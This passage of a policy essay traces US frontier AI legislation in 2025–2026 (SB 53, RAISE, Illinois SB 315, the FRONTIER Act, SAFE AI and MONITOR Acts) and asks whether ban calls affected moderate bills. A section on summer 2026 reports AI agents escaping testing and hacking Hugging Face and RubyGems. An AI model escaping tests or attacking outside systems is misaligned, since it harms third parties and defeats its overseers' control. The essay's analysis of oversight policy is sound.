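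The newer law also goes further in a few places. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They may not make materially false statements about those risks, although the law excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith.

### Why Wiener gave up so much

The experts Newsom appointed after the veto had a large influence on SB 53. In his *SB 53 Signing Message*, Newsom called their report a roadmap for regulating frontier AI. *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025) reported that Wiener built the bill around that report, worked with the governor's office and appealed directly to the big AI companies.

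Uncertain evidence was part of the case for starting with disclosure. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a warning that early safety measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary", but that waiting for proof could leave society unprepared. Making companies publish what they know is a sensible response to both worries. It also partly answers Lofgren's complaint that the science was too immature for SB 1047's requirements, so her complaint may have influenced the law more than the insults did.

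The expert report can't explain why legislators took the audits out of SB 53, though. A year later, the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* described independent outside assessment as one of the panel's primary recommendations. Pressure from companies is a more likely reason, given the other late changes that the California Legislature listed. Those changes cut the largest penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and kept assessments of internal models out of public view. Expert advice to gather more evidence would hardly have led legislators to keep those assessments from the public.

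Liability is a similar case. Newsom hadn't objected to it in his veto message, but it had frightened companies and investors, and Wiener advertised its absence. The removal of the shutdown duty is harder to explain. Li and others had attacked it as a "kill switch", and Wiener may not have wanted to repeat that fight for a clause that was hard to apply to open models.

These concessions won SB 53 a better reception. Anthropic's Jack Clark praised the bill for avoiding "prescriptive technical mandates", according to The Hill, though Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI did not endorse it. The concessions don't seem to have won over many legislators. LegiScan's *CA SB53* records a final Senate vote of 29 to 8, almost the same as SB 1047's 30 to 9. The main difference was that the governor signed SB 53.

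Opponents' accusations of doomerism may have affected the choice of sponsors. The California Legislature's analysis lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The first two had also sponsored SB 1047, but the list doesn't include the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, the SB 1047 sponsor that opponents had attacked most. Wiener may have wanted to give opponents less to attack, or the center may have had other priorities. Either way, its absence doesn't explain why the penalties fell.

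### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, the same month as Trump's order against state AI laws. Legislators then amended it to bring it closer to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers. They have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. But the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, notes in *Toward a Federal Framework* that RAISE has no whistleblower protections.

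Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028. Legislators had passed the bill by early June, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. At least one legislature was therefore willing to require audits, which California had dropped, even before that summer's hacking incidents became widely known and made audits easier to argue for.

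After Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, states passed three laws on frontier AI. All three were less demanding than SB 1047, and none restored its duty of care.

### Congress before the election

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had promoted the 2025 moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that two more members of each party joined them. The draft would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks and fined them up to $1 million a day for breaking its safety rules. In return, it would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people used AI.

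The draft defined catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage, which is nearly the wording of SB 53. Three House Republicans were proposing to put much the same premise as SB 53's into federal law, seven months after a leaked White House draft order had called that bill's premise purely speculative.

Roll Call reported objections mainly from people who wanted stricter rules. Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". Steinhauser, of the Alliance for Secure AI, liked that the draft addressed catastrophic risk but thought it did too little to justify overriding state laws.

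Obernolte and Trahan revised the regulatory part and introduced it on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). It was stronger than SB 1047 in one important way. SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general ask a court for an injunction, while the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use directly. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains how this would work:

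- The secretary could issue a provisional order lasting 45 days after a preliminary finding that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.
- A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days. To renew it, the secretary would have to make a new finding.
- The developer could demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.
- Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and deliberate ones would be crimes.

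The bill also required annual audits. Nat Purser, of the AI auditing group AVERI, called it "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement collected by Capitol Releases. But the bill's narrower preemption clause was still aimed at SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, so the stronger federal law would have limited states' ability to add to it.

On the same day, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026)).

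The Senate took up the subject later, and by September John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating their own bill. No text was public, but *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised Reuters' account of it. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of unsafe models, subject to appeal in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. If the account was accurate, Thune, the Republican majority leader, was considering a version of the duty of care that SB 53 had left out.

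The talks then stalled within three weeks. On September 10, two days after Coxon's post, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. By September 16, the window for action before the election was "essentially shut", according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). At the end of the month, Cruz and Klobuchar said the talks had stalled, and Cruz told Everett and Gold he was "frustrated by that" (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Only a weak measure on electricity costs still had a plausible chance before the election, according to *'Dumbfounds us all'* (News From The States, 2026).

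The bill stalled just after the loudest ban calls so far, but the reported disputes were about who should run the safety tests and whether to override state laws. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) also pointed to Trump's opposition to regulation. Any of these could have stopped the bill even without Sanders or Coxon.

Preemption held up the House bill too. Brett Guthrie partly endorsed the FRONTIER Act in October, the same week he backed a kill switch. But many Democrats considered the bill's preemption of state laws unacceptable, and their leaders resented Trahan for going over their heads, according to Hashim and Irwin. Dropping preemption risked losing Republicans, however, and Adam Thierer insisted that there would be no national compromise without it.

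### Stronger proposals after the midterms

The proposals grew bolder after the election, and their treatment of state laws changed completely.

| Proposal (2026) | Strongest provision | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day | Overrides those on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Emergency orders to suspend a model | Overrides new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports |
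| Senate talks, September | Duty of care and power to block releases | Overrides them |
| SAFE AI Act draft, December | Government standards and power to block releases | Leaves stronger ones alone |
| MONITOR Act, December | Government approval before release | Leaves stronger ones alone |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Power to block dangerous models | Leaves stronger ones alone |

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the last three. The MONITOR Act, by Senator Adam Schiff of California, would create full licensing. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. It is the only one of the three with a Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Most of it would not take effect for 18 months.

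The SAFE AI Act also comes closer to a pause than SB 1047 did. It would let the Commerce Department's AI testing body limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or what goes into developing them. Hashim and colleagues point out that officials could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. A strict enough limit would amount to a temporary pause. An opponent who called the act a first step towards a ban would have better evidence in the text than Chau had in 2024.

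California moved the same way on November 18, when Newsom recommended measures that went further than SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed. He called for state safety standards for every AI developer, mandatory outside testing, and state powers to cap the use of AI to design its own successors and to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

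Newsom's recommendations address his old complaint that SB 1047 left out smaller developers, so he may have meant it more seriously than his critics believed. They also carried little political risk for him, because he leaves office in January and his successor, Xavier Becerra, will have to deal with the companies. Becerra has promised to act quickly, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The only new outside-testing framework Newsom had signed by then, McNerney's SB 813, was voluntary.

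Even the White House, through its Super Intelligence Force, gave frontier developers until the end of December to hire outside safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues reported.

### The escapes of summer 2026

As calls for a ban grew louder, bills that would once have seemed extreme attracted support from both parties. This fits the view that radical demands make moderate ones easier to accept, but another development could have caused both the louder calls and the bipartisan support.

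That summer OpenAI's agents escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September The Wall Street Journal revealed that OpenAI's agents had also attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. By November Newsom's office had counted dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped testing and exploited weaknesses in outside systems.

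These incidents gave both supporters of a ban and supporters of milder rules a new reason to push for what they wanted, so the two demands could rise together even if neither affected the other. The incidents also undermined the old complaint that the dangers were hypothetical, at least for loss of control.

The incidents also exposed a gap in SB 53. Late in 2025, legislators narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that caused harm, and loss of control now counts only if it kills or injures someone. A company whose agents hacked another firm without hurting anyone probably didn't have to report it, unless the damage was enormous or the agents had deceived their developer. The FRONTIER Act removed the injury condition, and Newsom's new recommendations would expand incident reporting.

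Politicians mostly gave the incidents as their reason for acting. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, complained that companies wrote their own rules while their models broke out and hacked other firms (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, Trahan said she wanted Congress to act "before the next major incident". Neither mentioned a ban campaign, but a politician seeking Republican votes would have had good reason not to credit Bernie Sanders.

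A coalition letter to the Senate on September 16, published by ARI (2026), gave whistleblowers as a second reason. If the signers had Coxon in mind, his warning helped the case for binding standards even though he also wanted a temporary ban. The signers included Consumer Reports, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Future of Life Institute, which had organised both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement. In 2024 opponents had to search for links between a moderate proposal and people who wanted a ban. This time the list of signers showed such a link, and the other organisations evidently didn't think it would ruin their case.

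Too much happened in September to separate the effect of one event from another. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) list what followed Coxon's post within about a week. An Anthropic colleague put the chance of human extinction above 10%, the company said it had stopped research that could have produced biological weapons, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and the RubyGems story came out. Wimbish and Dayen thought the resulting panic was a terrible setting for making policy and wanted the government to use existing laws, so alarm may have reduced support for moderate bills on the left.

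The order of events is slightly more informative than the overall trend. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders and Lieu's kill switch were both public by July 23, six weeks before Sanders and Casar announced their ban, so their bill can't be why Republicans first accepted a power to suspend models. The superintelligence statement and Sanders's data-centre bill came earlier and could have contributed, but a more direct explanation is that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors had been revising their draft in response to criticism from safety groups.

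The timing doesn't rule out harm from the ban calls either. Perhaps the Senate would have agreed on a bill in September if Sanders had kept quiet, or perhaps the incidents were so alarming that they hid a backlash against the ban calls. Testing this would require a similar legislature that had heard about the same incidents but not the ban calls, and there isn't one.

The new Congress may not provide a clearer test of whether ban calls hurt moderate bills. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House if everyone voted. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026)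 expects the threat of a presidential veto to push Congress towards lighter rules. If that happens, the president's opposition to regulation could make the final law much weaker than the December drafts, however loud the ban calls are by then.
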